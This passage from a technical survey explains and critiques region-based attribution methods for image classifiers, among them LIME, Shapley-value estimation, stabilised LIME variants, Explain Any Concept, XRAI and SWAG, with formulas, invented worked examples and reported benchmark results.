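Blücher and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for filling in removed regions with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Of the five fill-ins they tested, it kept the probability of the original class highest. They took this as a sign of reliability, but a fill-in can also score high by painting the evidence back in. They themselves attribute the higher scores with SAM's outlines to leaked information. Their comparison with dropping patches in a vision transformer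 is more convincing. The diffusion fill-in had nearly the same effect as dropping the patches, both on the output and on the activations inside the network. Dropping patches cannot restore evidence, so repainting was probably not the main reason for the high score when regions were chosen at random.

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) combined LIME with LaMa, a fast inpainting model. In a photograph of a plaster that the classifier labelled "band-aid", LIME ranked the plaster first when LaMa filled in the masked regions, but not with any of eight simple colour fills. When they masked three rose hips in another photograph, LaMa painted them back because the superpixels had missed a thin rim of each fruit. Widening the mask removed the rose hips. In further examples, widening it by 8 pixels made the object disappear and sharply lowered the classifier's confidence. However,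 a wider mask also covers part of the neighbouring regions, so their influence enters the score.

Lindl and colleagues measured realism as the distance between edited and real images in a network's internal features, where lower is better. The inpainting model LaMa scored 6.7, filling with the average colour scored 30.5, and an older inpainting model scored 56.5, so inpainting is not always more realistic than a flat colour. The measure also doesn't test whether the object is gone, since a model that restored every removed object perfectly would get an excellent score.

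Explanation quality improved less. Using 100 photographs and one classifier, Lindl and colleagues scored explanations by whether a crop around the highlighted area was small and still gave the right class, with lower scores being better. The average was −1.82 for LaMa with masks widened by 3 pixels and −1.63 for ordinary LIME, but scores for individual images varied by much more than this difference. Repeated runs with LaMa agreed with each other slightly less, because the way LaMa fills a gap depends on which other regions are missing. Each explanation took about 12 seconds with LaMa, compared with 4 for ordinary LIME.

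Generated content can also add new evidence to the image. Blücher and colleagues note that the classifier's output shifts towards whatever the diffusion model paints. Averaging over several versions would help, but each one requires more computation. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a diffusion model to repaint important patches as the classifier's second-choice class. It stops at 50% of the image, because beyond that the diffusion model often reached the second class just by adding another object. It also had to use classes that the diffusion model could paint, since the model failed on some fine-grained ones. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) objects that generative fill-ins add a second opaque model to the explanation.

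Better generators won't solve the problem of restored evidence, and may make it worse. If someone masks a dog's muzzle and leaves the body, a good inpainting model should paint a muzzle. The probability of "Labrador" then hardly changes, so the muzzle gets a low score even if the classifier depends on it heavily. A low score under a generated fill-in can mean either that the classifier didn't use the region or that the generator put it back. One can tell which by looking at the filled images.

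## Scoring regions by switching them on and off

Once the regions and the fill-in are fixed, the remaining choices are which regions to hide together and how to turn the classifier's outputs into one number per region. The simplest method is to hide one region at a time, but this gives no credit to duplicated evidence, such as two ears when either one is enough for the classifier to output "Labrador". LIME and the Shapley value instead use many combinations of hidden regions.

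### LIME for images, step by step

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs. It fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one image and uses the coefficients as scores. For an image with $d$ regions, the procedure is:

1. Cut the image into regions, by default with quickshift.
2. Draw a random list $z'$ of $d$ ones and zeros, where 1 means that a region stays visible and 0 means that it is hidden.
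3. Build the matching image $z$ by putting the fill-in over the hidden regions.
4. Run the classifier on $z$ and record $f(z)$, the probability of the class in question.
5. Give the sample a weight $\pi$ that is larger the closer $z$ is to the original image.
6. After $N$ samples, fit a linear model that predicts $f(z)$ from $z'$.
7. Read off one coefficient per region. A positive coefficient means that showing the region raises the probability.

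Ribeiro and colleagues define the weight in step 5 with an exponential kernel:

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$D$ is the distance from the original and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls as $D$ grows. For images, they suggest the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) apply this distance to the on/off lists rather than the pixels, so $D^2$ is the number of hidden regions $h$ and the weight is $\exp(-h/\sigma^2)$.

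The fit in step 6 finds the constant $w_0$ and the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i\big(f(z_i) - w_0 - w\cdot z'_i\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The last term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. The 2016 version instead used Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to choose at most $K$ regions, and then fitted their weights by ordinary least squares.

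*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which applies LIME to document images, notes that the regression uses the on/off lists, not the image itself. The linear model therefore contains no information about what a region looks like.

Running the classifier takes most of the time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network. In *SLICE* (2024), Bora, Terhörst and colleagues measured about 19 seconds for a later version of Inception and 12 seconds for ResNet-50.

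A linear model may describe the classifier poorly even close to the image, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring how well it fits the sampled outputs and showing the result to the user. The linear fit has some theoretical support. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that LIME gives sensible explanations for linear models and simple shape detectors. For smooth models, its coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel, although LIME never computes a gradient.

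### The Shapley value of a region

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the regions, and the payoff $u(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. Adding region $i$ to $S$ changes the output by $u(S\cup\{i\}) - u(S)$, its marginal contribution. With $n$ regions, the Shapley value of region $i$ is

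$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{k}}\sum_{\substack{S\not\ni i\\ |S|=k}}\big[u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\big]$$

The inner sum covers all sets of $k$ other regions, and dividing by the number of these sets gives the region's average contribution at that size. The outer sum then averages over the sizes. The result equals the region's average contribution over all orders in which the regions can be switched on.

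The exact calculation needs the classifier's output for every possible set of visible regions, and $n$ regions have $2^n$ such sets. Three regions need 8 outputs, 20 need about a million and 50 need about $10^{15}$. At 10 milliseconds per image, 20 regions would take nearly three hours and 50 would take more than 350,000 years.

Practical methods therefore estimate the value from a sample. They can draw random orders, record how much the output changes when each region appears, and average the changes. KernelSHAP instead fits a linear model, as LIME does, but without a penalty and with different weights. Tan and colleagues give the weight of a sample with $k$ of $d$ regions visible as

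$$\pi = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

The weight is infinite when all regions are off and when all are on, so the linear model must match the classifier exactly in both cases. Owen values, which are related to Shapley values, require fewer queries because they follow a hierarchy of regions.

### An invented example

Suppose a photograph has three regions, a dog $D$, a guitar $G$ and a background $B$. Each letter is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The classifier and all the numbers are invented. Its score for "Labrador" is

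$$0.05 + 0.45D + 0.10G + 0.20DB$$

The last term is an interaction because the background adds 0.20 only when the dog is visible. The table lists the score for all eight images and the predictions of two linear models.

| Visible regions | Classifier | Unweighted linear fit | Fit with a very narrow kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Dog | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Guitar | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
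| Background | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Dog, guitar | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Dog, background | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Guitar, background | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The regions can appear in six orders. The dog adds 0.45 in the three orders where it comes before the background and 0.65 in the three where it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The background adds 0.20 when it comes after the dog and nothing when it comes before, so its value is 0.10. The guitar always adds 0.10. The three values sum to 0.75, the difference between the full image (0.80) and the empty one (0.05).

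We now fit a linear model to all eight images with equal weights and no penalty. Each coefficient is the average score of the four images that show the region minus the average of the four that hide it. For the dog that is 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55, and the guitar and background both get 0.10. These are the Shapley values again. The constant is zero, so the linear model predicts 0.75 for the full photograph, while the classifier gives 0.80. The linear model adds up separate contributions, so it cannot represent a bonus that depends on two regions together, and it is off by 0.05 on every image.

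KernelSHAP's weights would give the same coefficients with a constant of 0.05. That fit is right for the full and empty images, but it overestimates four of the other images by 0.10.

The two sets of values agree here because the only interaction involves two regions, and both methods split it in half. If the score had another term, $0.12DGB$, each region's Shapley value would rise by 0.04, but each coefficient in the unweighted fit would rise by only 0.03.

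LIME's closeness weights change the scores too. With weights of $\exp(-h/\sigma^2)$ and no penalty, the fit to all eight images gives the dog $0.45 + 0.20p$ and the background $0.20p$, where

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

A very wide kernel makes $p$ one half and returns the Shapley values. At $\sigma = 1$ the dog gets about 0.60 and the background 0.15. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the default for images according to Tan and colleagues, they get 0.65 and 0.20, as in the last column of the table. These are the drops from hiding each region alone, so a narrow kernel gives the same scores as the one-at-a-time plan and also misses duplicated evidence. The background's score is twice what it was with the very wide kernel, although the classifier is the same. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, write that there is no effective way to find the best kernel settings, and that people try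 several and see which explanations make sense, a procedure that selects for plausibility.

### Why LIME's answers vary between runs

With only three regions, one can use all eight images. With 20 or more, LIME has to draw a random sample, so each run fits its linear model to different images. Zhao and colleagues ran LIME three times on a photograph that a network had labelled "Bernese mountain dog", with a 20-second limit that allowed about 100 samples per run. The three runs highlighted noticeably different superpixels. Bora and colleagues found superpixels that counted for the class in one run and against it in another.

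Even with thousands of samples, repeated runs can rank different superpixels highest. Tan and colleagues explained each of 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds and compared the 20 top-ranked superpixels from each run. With the default width and more than 2,000 samples, the overlap between runs (shared superpixels divided by all superpixels in either list) was about 0.4, which means two lists of 20 shared about 11 superpixels. For one photograph, the overlap stayed below 0.4 even with 16,384 samples.

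They trace the problem to the weights. If each of 20 regions has an even chance of being hidden, a typical sample hides ten, and at $\sigma = 0.25$ its weight is about $10^{-70}$. A sample with one hidden region has a weight of only about $10^{-7}$, and only about 2 in 100,000 samples hide one region or none. The data then have almost no influence on the fit, so the ridge penalty pushes all the coefficients close to zero, and small random differences determine their order. In the experiments, the linear model explained almost none of the variation in the classifier's outputs at $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$.

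Ribeiro and colleagues had expected weighting to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but LIME became more stable at small widths when Tan and colleagues switched the weights off. Tan and colleagues' figures depend on measuring distance by the number of hidden regions. With another distance measure, a width of 0.25 would produce different weights.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* that another cause is that random samples may cover the range of the classifier's outputs too thinly for a good fit. LIME then sometimes returns very small, almost uniform coefficients and identifies no relevant region. They propose stratified sampling, which divides the possible samples into groups, draws from each group and corrects for the changed proportions.

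### What the stabilised versions change

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, change the number of samples. Their method builds on the Lasso version of LIME, which adds features one at a time and always takes the one most correlated with what the model has yet to explain. At each step, S-LIME tests whether the leading feature would probably still beat the runner-up in a fresh sample. If the test fails, it raises the number of samples from $n$ to

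$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_{p_n}}\right)^2$$

and starts again. $Z_\alpha$ is the test statistic needed for significance, and $Z_{p_n}$ is the one observed. With 1,000 samples, a required value of 1.645 and an observed value of 0.8, the next round would use about 4,200. Zhou and colleagues recommend an upper limit, because the test may never succeed when two features matter equally. Their illustration of the problem used medical data in a table rather than images. Over 100 runs of ordinary LIME with 1,000 samples each, only three features always made the top five.

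BayLIME adds prior knowledge, meaning an estimate of each region's importance from some other source. In the simplest case, with one region, the score is a weighted average of the prior estimate $\mu_0$ and LIME's estimate $\hat\beta$:

$$\mu = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+m}\,\mu_0 + \frac{m}{\lambda+m}\,\hat\beta$$

Here the prior counts as $\lambda$ samples, and $m$ is the effective number of new samples. The prior is the same in every run, so it reduces the variation between runs. Without prior knowledge, BayLIME is as inconsistent as LIME.

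Zhao and colleagues tested BayLIME on traffic-sign classifiers with a backdoor, a planted pattern that forces a wrong answer. Because the pattern's position is known, they could check whether an explanation found it. They used the output of a backdoor detector as the prior. For one type of attack, the average IoU with the true pattern was 0.150 for the detector, 0.599 for LIME and 0.637 for BayLIME. For the other, the scores were 0.000, 0.385 and 0.406. The gains over LIME are small, but the detector's poor prior did not make BayLIME worse than LIME in these tests.

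A bad prior can also pull every run toward the same wrong score. Suppose the background's true score is 0.10, two LIME runs give 0.05 and 0.15, and the prior is 0.30 with as much weight as the samples. The BayLIME scores are 0.175 and 0.225. They are closer together than the LIME scores, but both are further from the true score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be "consistently and robustly bad", and reply that all Bayesian methods depend on good priors.

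GLIME changes how LIME draws its samples. Its GLIME-Binomial version draws images close to the original more often and weights all samples equally, whereas LIME draws evenly and then gives most samples a tiny weight. Each region stays visible with the probability $p$ from the invented example. With enough samples, the result is the same as LIME's. Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from 200 to 400 samples and claim that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME. However, their theorems only give numbers of samples that are sufficient for each method, so LIME may need fewer than its bound.

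The stability at the default width also has a simpler cause. By their formula, each region is hidden about once in nine million samples when $\sigma = 0.25$, so almost all of a few hundred samples would be the unaltered photograph. Runs based on identical images agree but contain hardly any information about the regions, so their agreement is weak evidence that the explanation is good.

Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of hiding regions. This avoids the arbitrary choice of what to fill hidden regions with. But, like a gradient, it measures sensitivity to small changes rather than the effect of losing a region.

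SLICE changes LIME in two ways. First, it refits the linear model 10,000 times on random resamples of the data to estimate how often each superpixel's coefficient is positive or negative. If a coefficient's sign can flip, SLICE stops varying that superpixel, repeats the procedure, and leaves the superpixel out of the explanation. Second, it replaces LIME's fill-in with a blur, choosing the blur strength at which a linear model best fits the classifier's outputs.

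Bora and colleagues compared SLICE with LIME and BayLIME on 100 photographs and two networks, with 20 runs each. SLICE was much more consistent in the signs and order of the superpixels. Blur alone accounted for more of this gain than dropping superpixels alone, which makes the result harder to interpret. Blur only partly removes a region, so the classifier's output hardly changes, and this helps make the fit more regular. SLICE took about four times as long as LIME (89 seconds against 19 on Inception).

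Researchers disagree about whether SLICE is more faithful than LIME. Bora and colleagues found that removing superpixels in SLICE's order lowered the output more than removing them in LIME's order, but the median advantage was only between 0.003 and 0.01. In *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025) repeated the work and added a third dataset. They confirmed that SLICE was more consistent but challenged the claim that it was more faithful, because LIME's regions often overlapped more with the outlines of objects. Overlap tests only location, so this result doesn't settle the question either. They also proposed GRID-LIME, which uses a structured grid and was more stable than LIME while requiring similar computation.

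### Explain Any Concept

All these versions keep LIME's linear model. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates Shapley values, with SAM masks as the players so that the regions correspond to things people recognise. It scores a set of regions by the classifier's probability for its original label when the other regions are masked. DSEG-LIME, from Knab and colleagues, also uses SAM regions but keeps the linear model.

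SAM leaves too many regions for an exact calculation, so they draw 50,000 sets of regions and average the marginal contributions. Even this took more than 24 hours for one image when every set went through the classifier. They therefore train a cheap substitute for the classifier, a surrogate, separately for each image:

$$f'(b) = f_{\text{fc}}\big(h(b)\big)$$

The input $b$ is the on/off list of regions. A small network $h$ turns it into features like those the classifier computes just before its last layer, and $f_{\text{fc}}$ is that last layer, copied unchanged. Sun and colleagues run the classifier on a limited number of masked images and train $h$ until the surrogate gives similar class probabilities. They then calculate Shapley values from the surrogate and show the set of regions with the highest total value. Read literally, this rule includes every region with a positive value, however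 small.

They explained the predictions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects. An insertion test starts from a fully masked image and reveals the regions from most to least important. A deletion test hides them in the same order. The score is the label's average probability during the test, in per cent, so a good ranking scores high on insertion and low on deletion. DeepLIFT, one of the methods they compared, passes contributions backwards through the network.

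| Test | Explain Any Concept | LIME | DeepLIFT | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, insertion | 83.4 | 76.6 | 75.2 | 64.5 |
| COCO, insertion | 83.4 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 54.6 |
| ImageNet, deletion | 23.8 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 26.6 |
| COCO, deletion | 16.6 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 20.1 |

Explain Any Concept came first in all four tests. LIME came second on insertion in Sun and colleagues' results, although they name DeepLIFT as the runner-up. On ImageNet, the insertion lead was 6.8 points over LIME and 8.2 over DeepLIFT. On deletion, the lead was at most 1.5 points. The methods it was compared with used superpixels, so the comparison can't separate the effect of SAM's regions from the effect of the scoring. In a separate study, six graduate students chose the most understandable explanation for 200 images, with three students judging each image. At least two of the three agreed on 184 images, and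 they chose Explain Any Concept for 137 of those.

A second experiment varied only the surrogate. On insertion, the full method scored 81.8 on ImageNet and 87.1 on COCO, while a plain linear surrogate scored 78.1 and 74.9. The scores fell to 50.4 and 42.9 when $h$ did not use the classifier's last layer, so copying that layer clearly helps. The full method took about four minutes per image on ImageNet, compared with about half a minute for the linear surrogate. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, since the full method's ImageNet deletion score was 23.8 in the first experiment and 12.5 in the second.

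The main objection to the method is that its Shapley values describe the surrogate, which may behave differently from the classifier. Sun and colleagues make the same objection to earlier surrogates and argue that sharing the last layer closes much of the gap. They give no scores for Shapley values from the original classifier, because the calculation took too long, so their results don't measure the remaining gap. They write that a run with slightly fewer samples scored much worse than the surrogates, but give no figures. The surrogate's form may also limit it. They describe the training as "a simple linear neural network learning scheme". If $h$ is linear, the raw class scores are sums of separate contributions from the regions, and only the softmax can produce interactions between them.

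More sampling cannot correct an inaccurate surrogate. If its output is off by at most 0.05 on every masked image, each marginal contribution can be off by up to 0.10, and so can each Shapley value. In the invented example, that would be enough to reduce the guitar's score to zero or double it. The errors may also cancel, as they did for the unweighted linear fit, which was off by 0.05 on all eight images but gave exactly correct Shapley values. Comparing the surrogate with the classifier on masked images left out of training would estimate the surrogate's error with far fewer queries than the full calculation.

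## Scoring regions by adding up pixel scores

LIME and Shapley methods have to run the classifier on many altered copies of an image. Another approach first gives each pixel an attribution, then adds up or averages the attributions within each region. This approach does not hide regions, so there is no need to choose what to fill them with, although the pixel method may need a baseline image that raises similar problems. XRAI, which Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this with integrated gradients.

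### XRAI step by step

XRAI first segments the image six times with Felzenszwalb's method, using scales ($k$ in the merging rule) of 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200. It ignores regions smaller than 20 pixels. Each segmentation covers the whole image, so regions from different segmentations overlap. A dog's ear, for example, may be its own region in one segmentation and part of the head in another. Kapishnikov and colleagues used several scales so that the result would not depend on one setting of the segmenter.

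XRAI then widens every region by 5 pixels. Region borders usually run along edges in the picture, and pixels on either side of a thin edge often have related attributions. Widening puts both sides in the same region.

The pixel attributions come from integrated gradients, computed once from a black baseline and once from a white one. With only the black baseline, the bright background received attribution but the centre of a black beetle received none. Adding the white baseline doesn't guarantee that every pixel is treated equally. Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that it gives every pixel an equal chance to contribute, because a pixel with value $x$ on a scale from 0 to 1 lies at a distance $x$ from black and $1-x$ from white, and these distances always add up to 1. But the formula multiplies the gradients by the signed differences $x$ and $x-1$. In a linear model that gives the pixel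 a weight $w$, the two attributions therefore add up to $w(2x-1)$, which is zero for a mid-grey pixel. In a deep network, the gradients differ along the two paths, so the cancellation is rarely exact.

The last step selects regions one at a time. Let $M$ be the mask, the set of pixels selected so far, and $A_i$ the attribution of pixel $i$. For each remaining region $s$, XRAI computes the average attribution of the pixels that $s$ would add to the mask:

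$$g_s=\frac{1}{|s\setminus M|}\sum_{i\in s\setminus M}A_i$$

It adds the region with the highest $g_s$, recomputes $g_s$ for the remaining regions, and repeats until the mask covers the image or no regions are left. It ranks the regions in the order it added them.

Suppose someone wants to explain "Labrador" for the dog with the guitar, and the mask already contains the muzzle, which has 400 pixels and a total attribution of 0.28 (all numbers here are invented). The head region contains both the muzzle and the ear, but only the pixels not already in the mask count toward its score.

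| Candidate | New pixels | Their total attribution | Per 1,000 new pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 200 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Whole head | 600 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Wall | 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Guitar | 1,500 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

XRAI adds the ear first, although the head would add more attribution in total. The head's remaining 400 pixels have a total attribution of 0.08, or 0.20 per 1,000 pixels, so XRAI adds the head next, then the wall and finally the guitar.

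A footnote in the XRAI paper gives a second version of the rule, which averages over the whole enlarged mask instead of only the new pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues used this version for the published results, although they write that the first can produce better ones. The two versions can rank regions differently. Once the mask covers the whole head (1,000 pixels, total 0.46), adding the guitar brings the average to 0.16 per 1,000 pixels, and adding the wall instead brings it to 0.12. The second version therefore ranks the guitar above the wall, even though the guitar counts against "Labrador", because the guitar is smaller and lowers the average less.

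### Why pooling might help

Kapishnikov and colleagues motivated pooling pixel scores with simulated two-pixel classifiers whose score peaks at 1. The plain gradient gives both pixels zero at the peak because the surface is flat there, and integrated gradients sometimes gives one of them zero.

The path between baseline and image doesn't affect the sum of the two pixels' integrated gradients. By completeness, that sum equals the image's score of 1 minus the baseline's score. Kapishnikov and colleagues write that it always equals 1.0, which is true only if the baseline's score is zero.

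This is weaker support for XRAI than it seems, because the two pixels make up the whole image. Completeness fixes only the image's total, so if the two pixels were in different regions, one region could still get zero. Likewise, for the function that returns the smaller of two inputs, a region containing only the larger input would get zero.

The photograph of a cat and a dog shows why it can help to add up pixel scores by region. A plain gradient map for "cat" marks both animals, because removing the dog lowers the probability of "dog" and so raises that of "cat". Adding up signed scores within each region can distinguish the two. Kapishnikov and colleagues reason that adding the cat to an empty picture raises the probability of "cat" from near 0 to 1.0, and that adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6, so the dog's region should get a score of about −0.4.

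The dog's total was negative in their photograph, but completeness doesn't require that. The argument compares three different pictures, whereas completeness only requires the attributions for the final one to add up to about 0.6, and other divisions between cat and dog would give the same total. The negative sign also depends on explaining the softmax probability, in which the classes compete, because the raw "cat" score doesn't have to fall when a dog appears.

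### Errors that pooling passes on

Averaging reduces errors that vary randomly from pixel to pixel, but not errors that the pixels share. If a poor baseline makes every pixel score in a 400-pixel region 0.0002 too low, the region's total is 0.08 too low and its average is 0.0002 too low. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for tissue images, warns that an unsuitable baseline can distort integrated gradients, and that too few integration steps can leave the result sensitive to differences in staining and between scanners. Both errors carry over from the pixel scores to the region's score, and the region's clean outline makes them harder to notice.

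The choice of pixel method therefore matters as much after pooling as before. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Pooling might reduce differences caused by scattered noise, but not differences in which parts of the image receive high scores.

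Pooling can also hide evidence. In a photograph of a balloon, XRAI left out some areas with high pixel attributions because the attributions across their regions summed to nearly zero. Kapishnikov and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the pixel scores were noise. But a region with strong evidence for the class and equally strong evidence against it would be left out too.

XRAI depends on the trained model only through its pixel scores. To check whether these scores depend on the model, Kapishnikov and colleagues compared integrated gradients for a network trained on correct labels with those for a network trained on random labels. With black and white baselines, the map for the correctly trained network marked the pixels of a handwritten digit, while the map for the other network was random.

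### Results in 2019

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared XRAI with other methods on ImageNet. To produce the softmax curve, they started with a blurred photograph, sharpened the areas that a method ranked highest and tracked the probability of the original class. To measure localisation, they compared each method's maps with outlines of the objects. Both scores are areas under a curve (AUC), and higher is better.

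| Method | Softmax curve, ResNet-50 | Softmax curve, Inception | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.836 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 | 0.742 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.729 |
| Integrated gradients, black | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.710 |

XRAI scored far higher than integrated gradients with the same two baselines, so pooling and selecting regions clearly changed the result. Its lead over Grad-CAM is less secure. Grad-CAM did better on ResNet-50's softmax curve, although Kapishnikov and colleagues write that XRAI outperforms all other methods. On a second curve, which tracks accuracy instead of probability, XRAI led by only 0.001 on ResNet-50 and 0.003 on Inception.

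XRAI has a large lead in localisation, but this measures how well it finds the object. Regions that follow colour edges will often fit an object's outline better than scattered pixels or a stretched 14 × 14 grid, whatever evidence the classifier used. The pictures show one practical advantage over Grad-CAM, which tends to pick one spot and expand it. For a Sussex spaniel, Grad-CAM started from one eye, while XRAI picked out both eyes and the snout separately.

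### SWAG

XRAI is slow. *SWAG* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2021) reports that XRAI took about 31 seconds per image on an older graphics card, compared with about 5 for LIME and 0.03 for Grad-CAM. The paper's own method, Superpixels Weighted by Average Gradients, took 0.07 to 0.18 seconds because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The backward pass uses guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network. SWAG takes the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour channels and averages these values within each of about 300 SLIC superpixels. Because it uses absolute values, no region can get a negative score, so SWAG cannot show that the dog counts against "cat".

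Hartley and colleagues also changed how SLIC forms the superpixels. They added each pixel's saliency to the distance that SLIC uses for clustering:

$$D'=\sqrt{\left(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\right)^2+\left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2+\left(\frac{d_g}{w_g}\right)^2}$$

Here $d_c$, $d_s$ and $d_g$ are the differences in colour, position and saliency, and a larger $w$ reduces the influence of its term. Borders now tend to separate pixels of high saliency from pixels of low saliency, as well as pixels of different colours. A third version leaves out colour, so only the saliency map and position shape the regions.

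Hartley and colleagues ran a deletion test that blacked out pixels. These are the ImageNet results, where lower is better:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.105 | 0.137 |
| LIME | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| SWAG, ordinary superpixels | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| SWAG, colour and saliency | 0.084 | 0.109 |
| SWAG, saliency only | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Guided backpropagation, not pooled | 0.051 | 0.074 |

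SWAG beat the other region methods on all the networks and datasets except ResNet-50 on a dog-breed dataset, where LIME came first. The last row is less favourable to pooling because the pixel map did better than any of the regions made from it. Hartley and colleagues consider this comparison unfair to region methods because pixel maps are inherently more precise.

The ranking changed when they retrained the network after each stage of removal so that it could adapt to images with missing pixels. On a set of bird species, test accuracy averaged over the whole process was 0.173 for SWAG and 0.231 for guided backpropagation, where lower is again better. This suggests that the pixel map's advantage in the first test came partly from how the original network responded to scattered black pixels. XRAI took too long to include in the retraining test.

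SWAG depends heavily on guided backpropagation. With plain gradients, its deletion score on ResNet-50 worsened from 0.119 to 0.190, about the same as the 0.188 it got by pooling the output of an edge detector that doesn't use the network. On the same network, SWAG's boxes missed the object in at least 50.7% of images, compared with about 48% for boxes from a blob in the centre of every image.

When the saliency map shapes the regions, an error in the pixel scores affects both a region's score and its borders, so a spurious bright patch can become a neat region with a high average. But the saliency-shaped regions also improved LIME, which scores regions by hiding them rather than by averaging gradients. Its deletion score on ResNet-50 fell from 0.126 to 0.099. This is better evidence that the borders are useful, because the region scores came from a different method.

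### Pooling over Neuro-Activated Superpixels

Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS) take their borders from the classifier's activations. Boubekki and colleagues averaged several existing saliency maps within these regions, including maps from XRAI, which had already pooled pixel scores. Averaging within NAS regions improved XRAI's localisation of birds on all three networks they tested. On ResNet-18, its score (the average success rate at three levels of overlap) rose from 31.3 to 36.2 with NAS regions and to 32.2 with SLIC regions. At the strict level of 70% IoU, XRAI's success rate rose from 6.0% to 11.3% with NAS.

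Pooling over NAS often lowered the success rate at the lenient threshold of 30% IoU. It also lowered the overall score on two of the three networks for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the layers as relevance scores. Boubekki and colleagues suggest that a smooth map is an advantage when a rough box is enough.

They also removed regions from least to most salient and measured how well the class score held up, where higher is better. For LRP, the result rose from 25.1 to 61.3 with NAS and 69.3 with SLIC. For integrated gradients, it fell from 47.7 to 46.9 with NAS and 42.1 with SLIC. Kapishnikov and colleagues had argued for pooling integrated gradients scores, so this counts against their argument, but the test itself is doubtful. When Boubekki and colleagues searched for a removal order that would score well, the order they found for one photograph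 removed the bird first, and the network still recognised the bird from the shape of the hole.

A more specific test used clusters learned from all the training images of birds. One cluster contained heads, tails, eyes and long feathers, and also a watermark that appeared in some photographs. For correctly classified birds, XRAI gave this cluster an average saliency of 0.544, compared with 0.358 for the others, while integrated gradients gave nearly equal values (0.446 and 0.441). XRAI's values were similar for misclassified birds, at 0.533 and 0.377. Only RISE, which averages many random masks, ranked this cluster first for correct predictions and another one first for wrong ones. Boubekki and colleagues count this in RISE's favour, but a network can also misclassify a bird because of its head or tail.

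### XRAI in recent comparisons

XRAI did well in a comparison on skin images. In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Aksoy (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to detect melanoma and compared seven methods on 500 images. Each method's score was the IoU between the area it highlighted and the outline of the lesion, combined over 19 cut-offs for what counts as highlighted. XRAI scored 0.184, LIME 0.141, Grad-CAM 0.115 and ordinary integrated gradients 0.061.

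The ranking depends partly on the cut-off, and at 0.7 LIME scored 0.157 and XRAI 0.148. For small lesions, XRAI scored only slightly higher than the next method, a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image (0.106 to 0.096), although Aksoy writes that XRAI "substantially outperformed all alternatives". The test also measures only location. The network missed 40% of the melanomas in the test set, and a faithful explanation of a wrong answer doesn't have to cover the lesion.

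The methods ranked differently on the bird photographs, where XRAI's localisation score on ResNet-18 was 31.3, compared with 36.7 for integrated gradients and 57.1 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Felzenszwalb's method probably segments skin lesions better than birds among branches, because many lesions are single patches that differ in colour from their surroundings. The two tests also turn maps into areas differently, so neither result can be used to predict how well XRAI will do on another kind of image.

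Developers still use XRAI in medicine. *An Explainable Web-Based Diagnostic System for Alzheimer's Disease* applies it to brain scans and presents it as considerably more coherent, stable and clinically relevant than pixel methods. Broader comparisons sometimes omit XRAI. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) examined 15 other attribution methods and found that integrated gradients spread its scores differently from one dataset to another.

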